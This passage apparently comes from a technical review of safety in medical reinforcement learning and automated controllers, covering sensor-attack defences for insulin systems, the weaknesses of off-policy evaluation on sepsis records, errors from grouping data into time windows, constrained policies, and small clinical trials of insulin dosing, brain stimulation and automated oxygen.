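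Plausibility checks can miss false readings. *KnowSafe* (2023) describes 17,640 simulations of faults and attacks on 20 patients, in which the false values stay within the controller's accepted range. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) adds a detector for believable readings that make a low or normal glucose level look high. The attacker in *ROAST* (2026) can also read the patient's other data on a compromised phone and keep the false values consistent with that data. Comparing glucose with heart rate therefore helps little if both measurements pass through that phone.

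False alarms also limit what a monitor can do. A monitor that checks every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would produce about three false alarms daily. If each one suspended insulin, the monitor could cause high glucose.

*GlucOS* (2024) addresses a different threat, a malicious dosing model that may request any amount of insulin. It assumes that nobody has attacked the sensor or the pump. A system may need both kinds of protection, because a safeguard against a malicious model can still act on a false reading.

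### Allowing for a false sensor

A barrier-function filter also needs correct readings, since its guarantee applies to the true state. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) therefore requires each action to be safe in every state that is possible if some sensors are false. In the earlier cruise-control example, suppose the camera puts the gap at 46 m and the radar puts it at 40 m. Either reading could be false, so the filter brakes at 1.7 m/s², as the shorter gap requires. An attacker can still cause unnecessary braking, but cannot hide a short gap by falsifying the camera alone.

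The guarantee depends on how many sensors the attacker controls, as *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) proves for linear systems. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reports tests in which such a filter kept a drone out of unsafe areas while one of its two sensor units was under attack. If an attacker controls both units, the filter may rule out the drone's true state.

This approach is harder to apply to insulin. If one glucose sensor reads 60 mg/dL and another reads 250, no dose is right for both. Withholding insulin is safer at first, but an attacker who kept one reading low could prolong the suspension until the patient developed ketoacidosis. A finger-prick blood test would show which reading to trust, as long as the result did not reach the controller through the same compromised phone.

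## Studies of past hospital records

Hospital records come from real patients, whose bodies may not behave as a simulator's equations predict. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) note in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that medical researchers generally train agents on such records to avoid trial and error on patients. Researchers often test the finished policy on records too, according to *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*.

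Many of these studies concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agent chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The data usually come from MIMIC, a series of intensive-care databases from a hospital in Massachusetts. Most researchers follow the "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It divides each stay into four-hour steps and offers 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.

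### Estimating how an unused policy would have performed

Records show how patients fared under their clinicians' decisions. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how they would have fared under a different policy.

One method, importance weighting, relies on patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use a version that works like this:

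1. The program estimates from the records how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment in each state.
2. At each step of a patient's stay, it takes the treatment that the patient received. It divides the new policy's probability of choosing that treatment by the clinicians' probability.
3. It multiplies these ratios over the whole stay to get the patient's weight, w.
4. It averages the patients' returns, G, using the weights:

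estimated return = Σ wG / Σ w

Suppose a policy recommends one treatment at each of ten steps, and clinicians choose the same treatment 70% of the time. The chance that a patient received the policy's treatment at every step is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. In a database of 20,000 patients, that is about 565 people. Each of them has a weight of about 35, and everyone else has a weight of zero.

If 15% of the 565 patients died, the margin of error on the death rate would be about 3 percentage points either way, too wide to detect a small improvement. The sample is even less informative about rare harm. If the policy caused a fatal overdose in one patient in 1,000, there would be a 57% chance that none of the 565 suffered one. An estimate of CVaR for the worst 1% of outcomes would depend on five or six people.

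Shorter steps make the problem worse. With hourly decisions over 40 hours, instead of ten four-hour steps, only about 296 patients would have received the treatment the policy recommended throughout, even if clinicians agreed with it 90% of the time.

In practice the weights vary, and a few patients can dominate the result. Researchers measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, because that one patient carries about half of the total weight.

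Sun and Tang used 18,377 intensive-care stays and kept 15% of them, about 2,760, for testing. They rewarded only survival, so a policy's score can be read as its estimated survival rate. The table gives their results for policies trained on hourly steps. The clinicians' survival rate was 94.1%.

| Length of step in the test data | Effective sample size | Estimated survival (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
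| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8% (93.5–97.9) |
| 2 hours | 74 | 93.5% (91.1–95.8) |
| 4 hours | 163 | 94.9% (92.7–96.9) |
| 8 hours | 341 | 94.1% (92.2–95.7) |

Every range includes the clinicians' rate, so none of these results establishes an improvement. Sun and Tang also found that candidate policies with very small effective samples scored close to 100%, and that scores fell as the samples grew. A developer who picks the policy with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one with little evidence behind it. Sun and Tang guarded against this by requiring a minimum effective sample size, but they had to choose it by hand.

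Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* that importance weighting can even favour an obviously dangerous policy. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 900 are mildly ill and 100 are critically ill. Clinicians leave half of the mildly ill untreated, and 2% of the mildly ill die with or without treatment. Clinicians treat all the critically ill, and half of them die. The overall death rate is 6.8%. When a policy of never treating anyone is evaluated on these records, the critically ill all have a weight of zero because clinicians treated them all. The policy matches only the 450 untreated patients with mild illness, so its estimated death rate is 2%.

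Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for patients who followed the policy throughout. It trains a network to predict the return that the policy would earn from each state:

1. The program takes one recorded step, consisting of a state, the treatment given, the reward and the next state.
2. It finds the treatment that the new policy would choose in the next state, and the network's current estimate of the return from that choice.
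3. It adds the reward to this estimate, after any discounting, and moves the network's prediction for the recorded state and treatment towards the total.
4. It repeats this across all the records until the predictions settle.
5. It averages the predictions for the patients' first states, assuming that the policy chooses the treatment from the start.

This method uses every patient, but the estimate in step 2 may be for a treatment that clinicians rarely gave in that state. In the example with 70% agreement, 30% of these estimates are for a treatment the patient did not receive. If the network overestimates an untried treatment, step 3 passes the error back to earlier states.

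Importance weighting and fitted Q-evaluation can give very different scores for the same policy. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, report that one policy scored 9.18 by importance weighting and 18.42 by fitted Q-evaluation, while the clinicians scored 8.60 and 17.76. The policy scored higher than the clinicians by both methods, by 6.7% with importance weighting and 3.7% with fitted Q-evaluation.

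### When records omit the reason for a treatment

Both methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This assumption matters in *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025), where, among 35,239 intensive-care patients, those who received vasopressors or antibiotics died more often than those who did not. This is probably because sicker patients receive treatment earlier, which researchers call confounding by indication.

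A program can compare patients with similar recorded measurements, but clinicians may know more than they record. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* lists clinicians' judgement, earlier treatment and control of the infection's source among the factors that its data may not fully capture. The study used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that have little support in the data. According to the paper, this adjustment cannot remove bias in how clinicians selected patients for treatment.

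OVISS (2025), a study of more than 14,000 patients, evaluated an agent that decides when to start the vasopressor vasopressin. *ABC's of AI* reports that following the agent was associated with 19% lower odds of death. It also describes the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away such a result. The E-value for OVISS is about 1.46, so a hidden factor that changed both the chance of early vasopressin and the chance of death by that ratio could account for the whole benefit.

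Even if the benefit is real, it may have little to do with the learning method. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, told CHEST Physician that OVISS shows that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier, which guidelines already favour, but not that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

### A "superhuman" result for sepsis

Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, present their agent as an example of risk-aware treatment. They divided stays into hourly steps, sorted patients' measurements into 600 states and gave a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. They used 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing. They built a simulator from each set, which moves patients between states at the frequencies found in that set, and ran 10,000 simulated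 patients through it.

| Survival | Clinicians, training records | Clinicians, test records | Agent, training records | Agent, test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 90 days | 88.5% | 85.4% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| After 28 days | 89.6% | 89.6% | 99.95% | 87.1% |

The claim of superhuman performance depends on the agent's 3.4-point lead over the clinicians in 90-day survival on the test records. But 90-day survival under the clinicians' care differs by almost as much, 3.1 points, between the two sets of patient records. When Böck and colleagues repeated the training on ten random splits of the data, survival under the agent on the test records fell to about the clinicians' level.

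At 28 days, survival was 2.5 points lower under the agent than under the clinicians. It was also lower than the agent's 90-day survival, which is impossible for one policy in one group of patients, since anyone alive at 90 days was also alive at 28. The two results must come from different agents or simulators, and the contradiction suggests errors of at least a point or two. Simulating 10,000 patients does not reduce such errors, because the simulator contains no more information than the records used to build it.

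The near-perfect survival on the training records shows how closely the agent fitted them. Its best policy sometimes sent simulated patients into endless loops, so Böck and colleagues tested a modified version that chose the top-ranked treatment only half the time.

The study also does not test risk aversion. The agent learned the whole distribution of returns but chose the treatment with the highest average return. Böck and colleagues say they did not study objectives that penalise risk or variance. Even a convincing improvement would have been evidence for their learning method, not for weighing bad outcomes more heavily.

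### Caution where the data run out

Nanayakkara and colleagues use uncertainty to choose treatments. They trained a distributional agent on MIMIC-III with hourly steps and nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The reward was 15 for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments for changes in organ function. They trained several more networks on resampled data and measured uncertainty by how far the networks disagreed.

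The system scores each treatment by combining its expected return with the probability that a clinician would choose it, and lowers the score when uncertainty is high. One setting controls how much weight the agent gets relative to the clinicians, and another controls the penalty for uncertainty. The method resembles the uncertainty-aware filter at the junction, but here a clinician makes the final decision.

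Uncertainty was highest for patients who later died, and it rose as death approached. These patients most need a good decision, but they are rare and deteriorate for many different reasons. Penalising uncertainty can make the system avoid a poorly supported treatment, but it does not identify which treatment would work instead.

The agent consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not conclude that the clinicians were wrong, because families sometimes decide to stop intensive treatment and the training data did not include those decisions. The researchers also do not claim that patients would do better under the system, so the study demonstrates a way to express caution but does not show that it reduces harm.

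### Adding limits on harm

Several researchers have applied the constrained decision problem to past hospital records. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Tu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses stays of varying length, where a single reward may come only at the end. Most earlier models used short, fixed-length records.

Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, note that conventional sepsis agents had no safety constraints on doses or on the patient's condition. Their method sets cost limits that encode medical knowledge of physiological safety boundaries, and it also keeps the policy close to situations the data cover. They prove that a policy meeting both requirements stays in safe and reliable regions and performs nearly as well as the best policy the data support.

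On MIMIC-III, Yan and colleagues' policy had an estimated mortality 78% lower than the clinicians' and a reward 51% higher. A reduction of that size would lower the hospital mortality in Huang and colleagues' data from 14.5% to about 3%. No patient was treated under the policy, so the estimated reduction depends entirely on the evaluation method. The comparison also cannot show the effect of the constraint alone, because the policy differs from the clinicians' practice in many other ways.

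The best evidence for a constraint comes from a randomised trial rather than hospital records. In *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 1,360 patients in DURABLE, a trial of insulin treatments for type 2 diabetes. Patients received one of two randomly assigned treatments for 24 weeks. Those whose glucose was still too high then entered a second stage, where they were randomly assigned a treatment again.

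The reward was the fall in HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months. Risk was measured by a score based on the logarithm of the number of hypoglycaemic episodes, and each stage had its own limit on that score. The program works backwards, first finding the best rule for the second stage within that stage's limit, then the best rule for the first stage, given the second-stage rule.

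This procedure assumes that the risk in each stage depends only on the latest treatment. The assumption is reasonable for hypoglycaemia but not for a drug whose toxicity builds up over months. The table shows median results over 100 random splits of the patients into training and test groups.

| Limit on risk, first stage | Limit on risk, second stage | Fall in HbA1c (points) | Risk, first stage | Risk, second stage |
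|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| 1.005 | None | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 0.893 | None | 1.60 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 0.893 | 0.334 | 1.47 | 0.84 | 0.31 |

Tighter limits reduced both the risk of hypoglycaemia and the benefit. Without limits, the program started every patient on the more intensive insulin mix. With a limit of 1.005 on the first stage, it did so for only about half. The method and data stayed the same, so the tighter limits are the most likely cause of the lower risk.

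Randomisation makes this estimate much more reliable than those for sepsis, because the researchers know the probability of each treatment and no hidden judgement influenced which one a patient received. With two equally likely treatments at each of two stages, about a quarter of the patients follow any given policy at both stages, compared with 2.8% in the ten-step example. But the limits apply to average risk, so some patients may face a much higher risk.

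### Treatments and measurements in the wrong order

Confounding is a known weakness of hospital records. Two studies in 2026 found that researchers had also been introducing errors when they divided the records into steps.

Emory University describes one of these errors, which Shengpu Tang and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine*. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low at noon. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 1 pm, and the pressure is normal from then until 4 pm, so the average for the four hours is close to normal. If a program pairs that average with the treatment given in the same window, the doctor appears to have given the drug to a patient who did not need it.

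Tang and colleagues found this mistake in about 80% of the sepsis papers they examined, including their own earlier work. In nearly half of patient states, the resulting systems would recommend too much or too little treatment. If the test data contain the same mistake, the evaluation does not reveal it. In simulations based on clinical data, agents with the mistake did not change mortality, while agents without it reduced mortality by 8–10%.

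Pairing each treatment with the measurements from the window before it fixes this, but it can reverse cause and effect in another way, as Frost and colleagues show. Suppose glucose is normal all morning and jumps to 250 mg/dL at 1 pm, and a nurse increases the insulin 14 minutes later. The program now pairs the extra insulin with the normal morning readings, so the jump appears to follow the insulin, as if insulin raised glucose.

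Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping data into time windows reverses the order of a reading and the response to it, using the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for high readings followed by more insulin, and low readings followed by less. The typical delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. Even one-hour windows reversed the order in more than 70% of these pairs, because a reading and its response often fall in the same window. A response that comes 14 minutes after a reading has about a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour window, and a 94% chance with four-hour windows.

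Hourly steps, which both Böck and Nanayakkara used, are therefore still too long to avoid the problem. They also reduce the effective sample size, so a study that represents treatment more accurately can be harder to evaluate.

To measure the effect on patients, Frost and colleagues ran an experiment in the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator. A partly trained agent played the clinician, making decisions at random intervals of between ten minutes and two hours. The researchers trained three learning algorithms on its records, either with the original timing or regrouped, and tested each trained agent on six virtual patients it had not seen. They repeated the training 50 times for each combination of algorithm and timing.

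With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician whose records they learned from, and scored up to 60% lower than agents trained on the original timing. Yet fitted Q-evaluation on the grouped records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. The agents had learned treatments that looked good only because of the grouping, and the evaluation relied on the same distorted data.

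The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas real clinicians return sooner to patients who are deteriorating, so the loss in a hospital could be larger or smaller. On records with the original timing, the off-policy predictions were reasonably accurate, and two of the algorithms did better than the simulated clinician. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals and discounting later rewards by the time actually elapsed.

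### Whether a constraint inherits the error

A constraint does not protect against these problems if its cost is calculated from the same records. Suppose a patient's glucose is 50 mg/dL for one hour and 110 mg/dL for the next three. The four-hour average is 95, so a cost that counts averages below 70 is zero, although the patient had a dangerous low. Frost and colleagues found that averaging hid a significant number of both low and high readings in the intensive-care data.

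Grouping can also make a harmful policy appear to meet its limit. Suppose all patients in a group averaged a glucose of 100 mg/dL over the past four hours, but half were steady and the others swung between 50 and 150. Clinicians saw each reading as it arrived and continued insulin for 90% of the steady patients but only 10% of the others. Continuing insulin causes severely low glucose in 1% of the steady patients and 20% of the others.

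A policy that receives only the average continues insulin for everyone, so it causes a severe low in 10.5% of patients. But nine in ten of the recorded patients who continued insulin were steady, so the program estimates the risk at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. With a risk limit of 5%, the policy would pass and then cause about twice the permitted rate of severe lows.

*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) examines what happens when a dataset merges patients or users with different histories. It proves that, for a single decision, the data determine a policy's value only if everyone merged into one record and given the same treatment has the same importance weight. In this example, among patients who continued insulin, the correct weight is about 1.1 for those with steady glucose and 10 for those whose glucose swung. If the data no longer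 distinguish these two groups, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it.

The same problem affects limits inferred from clinicians' behaviour, as in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024). If clinicians stop vasopressors because a family has chosen to end treatment, a program without that information could learn that withholding the drugs from dying patients is safe. A paper presented at AMIA (2026), a medical informatics conference, calls the copying of harmful patterns "toxic mimicry" and warns that fitted Q-evaluation cannot detect it.

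Some constraints depend less on estimates from records. A maximum dose based on medical knowledge limits the action directly, so a program can enforce it without predicting what would happen to the patient. Yan and colleagues' physiological boundaries also come from medical knowledge, but whether a new policy would keep patients within them must still be estimated from records. Frost and colleagues did not train any agents under a constraint, so the size of the inherited error is unknown.

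Few studies have tested their policies in patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, published between 2016 and 2026, that trained agents on health records. Forty-three regrouped the data into regular intervals. Forty-five evaluated their policies only on past records, two used a simulator, and three reached a trial in patients.

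## Trials in patients

Few learned policies have been used in patients, and clinicians closely supervised the ones described here. Other automatic controllers follow rules and limits that engineers wrote, instead of learning by trial and error.

### Learned insulin doses for 16 inpatients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a system called RL-DITR on hospital patients in Shanghai. They developed it with the records of 12,981 inpatients, in two stages:

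1. One network, the patient model, learned to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to insulin. It divides each day into seven periods, such as before breakfast and after lunch.
2. A second network, the policy, proposed doses. The patient model predicted the results, and the program adjusted the policy to earn more reward.

For new patients from the same hospitals, the patient model's glucose predictions were wrong by an average of 2.1 mmol/L (38 mg/dL). The policy could therefore learn to rely on responses that real patients would not have.

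Each glucose reading gets a reward between −1 and 1. Any reading below 70 mg/dL gets −1, so 69 and 40 count as equally bad, although 40 is far more dangerous. Training maximised the average return, with no CVaR term and no limit on expected harm.

Wang and colleagues restrained the doses in other ways. They added a training penalty for differing from the clinician's dose, which keeps the policy close to ordinary practice, including its mistakes. The policy could choose only doses from 1 to 40 units, a range that excludes gross errors but still allows 40 units for a patient who needs 10. In the trial, a physician also reviewed the doses twice a day and could reject them. This check acts on each proposed dose, like a runtime filter, but relies on human judgement.

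Before the trial, three specialists agreed on reference doses for 40 past patients. The system's doses differed from theirs by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior, 1.27 for intermediate and 0.95 for senior physicians. The comparison measured agreement with experts but did not test the effect on glucose.

The trial took place between June and October 2022. Sixteen inpatients with type 2 diabetes received the system's doses for five days, and physicians accepted 90.2% of its recommendations.

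| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose, finger-prick tests | 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) | 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which Wang and colleagues defined as glucose below 2.2 mmol/L (40 mg/dL) or an episode that required another person's help. None had high glucose with ketosis, the build-up of acids that can lead to ketoacidosis.

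The trial had no comparison group, so the improvement may have little to do with the learned policy. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, and they ate standard meals. To calculate the sample size, Wang and colleagues assumed from earlier studies and their own hospital's data that glucose would start at about 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 mmol/L when clinicians adjusted the insulin, and it fell by the same amount with the system.

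The trial also cannot show which safeguard prevented severe lows, because every patient had the same dose range, trained policy and physician's check. Physicians rejected about one in ten recommendations, which may have included the most dangerous ones.

### A larger trial of a different program

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by some of the same researchers at three Shanghai hospitals. The trial assigned 75 inpatients with type 2 diabetes to insulin dosing by a program and 74 to dosing by senior physicians, for five days.

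The trial by Ying and colleagues should not count as a test of the RL-DITR policy, although it looks like a successor to the RL-DITR trial. Ying and colleagues credit their program to a different paper and do not describe it as reinforcement learning. They began screening patients in October 2021, eight months before the RL-DITR trial started.

Time in range was 76.4% with the program and 73.6% with the physicians, an adjusted difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to call the program "noninferior" if the interval excluded a loss of 6 points or more, which it did. The result does not establish that the program was better. Glucose was between 54 and 70 mg/dL for 3.3% of the time with the program and 3.1% with the physicians. Neither group had any readings below 40 mg/dL or any ketoacidosis.

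In the trial, senior physicians achieved nearly as good control as the program. Without this comparison group, readers might have overestimated the program's benefit.

Physicians accepted 752 of the program's 760 dose recommendations. If any of the eight rejected doses would have caused a severe low, the physicians' check partly explains why none occurred. Ying and colleagues did not test the program without that check or vary any limit on its doses.

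Other trials of "AI" dosing need the same scrutiny, because the label covers many methods. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, defines AI to include predictive analytics and decision-support systems. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a program based on Bayesian statistics. Reinforcement learning for insulin pumps has been tested less in people. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes a reinforcement learning controller that handles unannounced meals, but its developers evaluated it on virtual patients.

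### Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease causes tremor and slow movement. In deep brain stimulation, an implanted device sends electrical pulses to the affected part of the brain, usually at a constant strength set by a clinician. Constant stimulation drains the battery, and too much can impair speech or cause involuntary movements.

Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, trained policies to adjust the strength every two seconds and tested them on four patients. The state is the last 20 seconds of a brain signal, called beta amplitude, that tends to rise when symptoms are poorly controlled. The action is a fraction of the clinician's setting, from 0 to 1. The reward at each step is:

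- −0.3 × the fraction, if the signal is below a threshold
- −1 − 0.3 × the fraction, if it is not

Full strength therefore scores −0.3 when the signal stays low, and half strength scores −0.15. Half strength is better unless it makes a high signal at least 15 percentage points more likely. The reward penalises under-treatment without setting a limit on it.

The only hard limit prevents over-treatment by keeping stimulation at or below the clinician's setting. A policy that sometimes goes below that setting, and never above it, must use less energy than constant stimulation at that setting, so this part of the benefit is guaranteed. The more important outcome was whether symptoms stayed under control.

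Each patient came to the clinic about once a month and tried two to four policies in a day, in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes. Between these, the patient had a session of constant stimulation for comparison. The policies used 20% to 55% less energy than constant stimulation. In most comparisons, the brain signal, hand speed, tremor and patients' own ratings did not differ significantly between the two.

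That is weak evidence that the treatments work equally well, because a study this small can miss a real difference. The sessions with learned policies total about 15 hours across the four patients. Gao and colleagues also ran short sessions without stimulation, in which the brain signal changed significantly in every patient, so the measurements could detect a complete loss of treatment, though perhaps not a partial one.

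Between visits, Gao and colleagues retrained the policies on each patient's data and used off-policy evaluation to choose which to try next. They report that the estimates ranked the policies accurately. Most studies of hospital records cannot check their estimates this way.

Gao and colleagues compared a full-sized network with a compressed one better suited to an implanted device. Both had the same cap and the same kind of reward, so the trial does not show what the cap or the reward contributed to safety.

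Most work in this field is still done in simulation. Carter, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation*, object that recent learned controllers depend on signals that exist only in simulated brains. Their own controller uses signals that doctors can measure in patients, but they trained it on a computer model of the brain. *Differential modulation of movement speed with state-dependent deep brain stimulation* reports an experiment in which 24 patients received bursts of stimulation during fast or slow movements. The researchers used machine learning to estimate movement speed from brain signals, not to learn when to stimulate.

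### Insulin pumps that plan within limits

Many automated insulin pumps use model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the patient. A typical controller works like this:

1. It reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and estimates how much earlier insulin is still active.
2. It uses equations for the patient's response to forecast glucose over the next few hours under different plans for delivering insulin.
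3. It chooses the plan with the best forecast, usually with a heavier penalty for low glucose than for high. It considers only plans that stay within limits on the delivery rate.
4. It delivers the first dose in the plan and starts again at the next reading.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and the pump normally delivers one unit of background insulin an hour. The patient's glucose is 150 mg/dL, and the forecast with normal delivery is 60. Suspending delivery for an hour raises the forecast to 100, so the pump stops before glucose is low. If the forecast were 80, withholding half a unit would be enough to reach 100.

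The pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove insulin already in the body, which limits what it can prevent. If the patient had taken too much insulin with a meal and the glucose forecast were 20, suspending delivery for an hour would raise the forecast only to 60, so the patient would also need to eat. A constraint on predicted glucose can therefore become impossible to satisfy, as the braking limit did when the car was too close to a stationary vehicle.

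These controllers have a stronger clinical record than learned ones. Ying and colleagues note that closed-loop pumps have improved glucose control in trials in type 2 diabetes, but that cost, complexity and patients' reluctance limit their use.

A small randomised trial compared this approach with a neural network. Each patient used both controllers in turn, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*.

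| Measure | Model predictive control | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The network needed a sixth of the computation. The review concludes that machine learning may help in the near term by reducing the computation that proven methods need, rather than by replacing them. The trial compared whole controllers, so it does not measure the effect of either controller's limits.

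A pump can also stay within every limit and still cause harm if its sensor is wrong. For example, if a pump used one of the recalled sensors that read too low, its low-glucose protection would withhold insulin from a patient whose glucose was already high.

### Automated oxygen

In August 2026 researchers published SAVE-O2 AI, a randomised trial of a device that adjusts patients' oxygen. HealthDay (2026) called the treatment "AI-driven", but published descriptions of the device suggest a conventional feedback controller, which does not require a policy learned from rewards. Critical Care Reviews describes the device, the O2matic PRO100, as a "trend-based closed-loop system". *Products, Performance, and Technological Development of Ambulatory Oxygen Therapy Devices* reports that every second, an O2matic device in an earlier trial averaged blood oxygen saturation over the last 15 seconds and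 adjusted the flow, between 0 and 8 litres a minute, to keep saturation within a target range.

The company updates the software every year in response to customer feedback, according to *The technology*, part of a briefing by NICE, Britain's health technology assessor. These revisions to the algorithm are made by engineers, not learned by the device.

The maximum flow is an explicit limit on the action. A copy of the manual on manuals.online lists preset maximums of 15 litres a minute for asthma or pneumonia and 6 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). It suggests a maximum of about 3 for oxygen-sensitive patients. In some people with COPD, too much oxygen can cause carbon dioxide to build up dangerously.

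The trial, at four US hospitals, enrolled 300 adults who needed 1 to 10 litres of oxygen a minute. The device adjusted the oxygen for 152 of them, and nurses and respiratory therapists adjusted it for the other 148. The table combines results from Critical Care Reviews and from slides by the lead researcher, Douin, titled *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults*.

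| Outcome | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Time with saturation of 90–96% | 85% | 63% |
| Time below 88% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Time above 96% | 9% | 29% |
| Patients with respiratory failure | 14 of 152 | 11 of 148 |
| Deaths in hospital | 4 of 152 | 5 of 148 |

The device mainly prevented excess oxygen. It also reduced time with too little, but by much less. The trial found no clear difference in respiratory failure, deaths or time in hospital, but it was too small to show whether the device affects them.

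The size of the measured benefit depends on the sensor. Each patient wore two sensors, one for the device and one for the hospital's monitors. The device increased time in the target range by 28 percentage points according to its own sensor, but by only 14 according to the hospital's. The hospital's sensor gives the fairer test because the controller keeps its own sensor's reading in range even when that reading is wrong.

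The benefit also depends on the comparison group. An earlier trial, summarised in NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence*, found that patients spent 85.1% of the time in the target range with the device and 46.6% with manual control. The device's figure was almost the same as in the 2026 trial, so the larger benefit came from poorer results with manual control.

The researchers did not randomise patients to different maximum flows, so the trial cannot show what that limit contributed. Frequent adjustment is a more likely cause of the benefit. The device responded continuously, while staff typically checked patients every one to two hours in intensive care and every four to eight hours on ordinary wards. The researchers also set the device to aim for 92–94%, which left room for error within the 90–96% range that counted as success.

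One incident shows the weakness of limiting only a device's actions. While a patient slept, a poor sensor signal led the device to raise the oxygen flow to its maximum of 15 litres a minute. This limit was too high to prevent injury, and the patient had a nosebleed. The researchers then required humidified oxygen above 8 litres a minute, which makes a high flow less irritating but does not prevent a false reading from raising the flow.

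### What zero serious events can rule out

A trial without serious harm does not establish that the risk is zero. Suppose a treatment seriously harms a fraction p of patients, independently of one another. The chance that none of n patients is harmed is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest plausible rate after zero events is usually taken to be the p for which the chance of seeing no events, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. For small p, this chance is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so the highest plausible rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

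| Trial | Patients given the tested treatment | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain stimulation | 4 | 75% | 53% |
| RL-DITR | 16 | 19% | 17% |
| Randomised trial of insulin dosing | 75 | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Automated oxygen | 152 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The two insulin trials had no severe hypoglycaemia, and Critical Care Reviews reports no serious adverse events in the oxygen trial. The brain stimulation row shows what zero events would imply in a trial of that size. Even after the RL-DITR trial, the system's true rate of severe hypoglycaemia could plausibly have been as high as one patient in six. To lower that bound to one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 patients with no events, the same as the number of test trips at the junction.

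Duration matters too, because people with diabetes may take insulin for decades. Sixteen patients treated for five days provide 80 patient-days. If the days were independent and no severe episodes occurred, the upper bound on the risk would be 3/80, or 3.75% a day, equivalent to almost 14 episodes a year. The 375 patient-days planned for the program in the larger trial would lower that bound to about three a year, again assuming no episodes. Days from the same patient are not fully independent, so the uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest.

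The bound also applies only to similar patients under similar supervision. The oxygen trial randomised 303 of the 2,663 people screened. It excluded patients whose doctors expected them to need more breathing support soon, and a wrong adjustment might harm those patients most. In the insulin trials, a physician could reject the dosing system's doses, so the bound covers the system and physician together, not the system alone.

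Even when events do occur, a small trial may not show whether a device helps or harms. The estimated rate of respiratory failure was 1.42 times as high with automated oxygen as with manual control, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 3.17, so the device might have reduced the rate by more than a third or tripled it.

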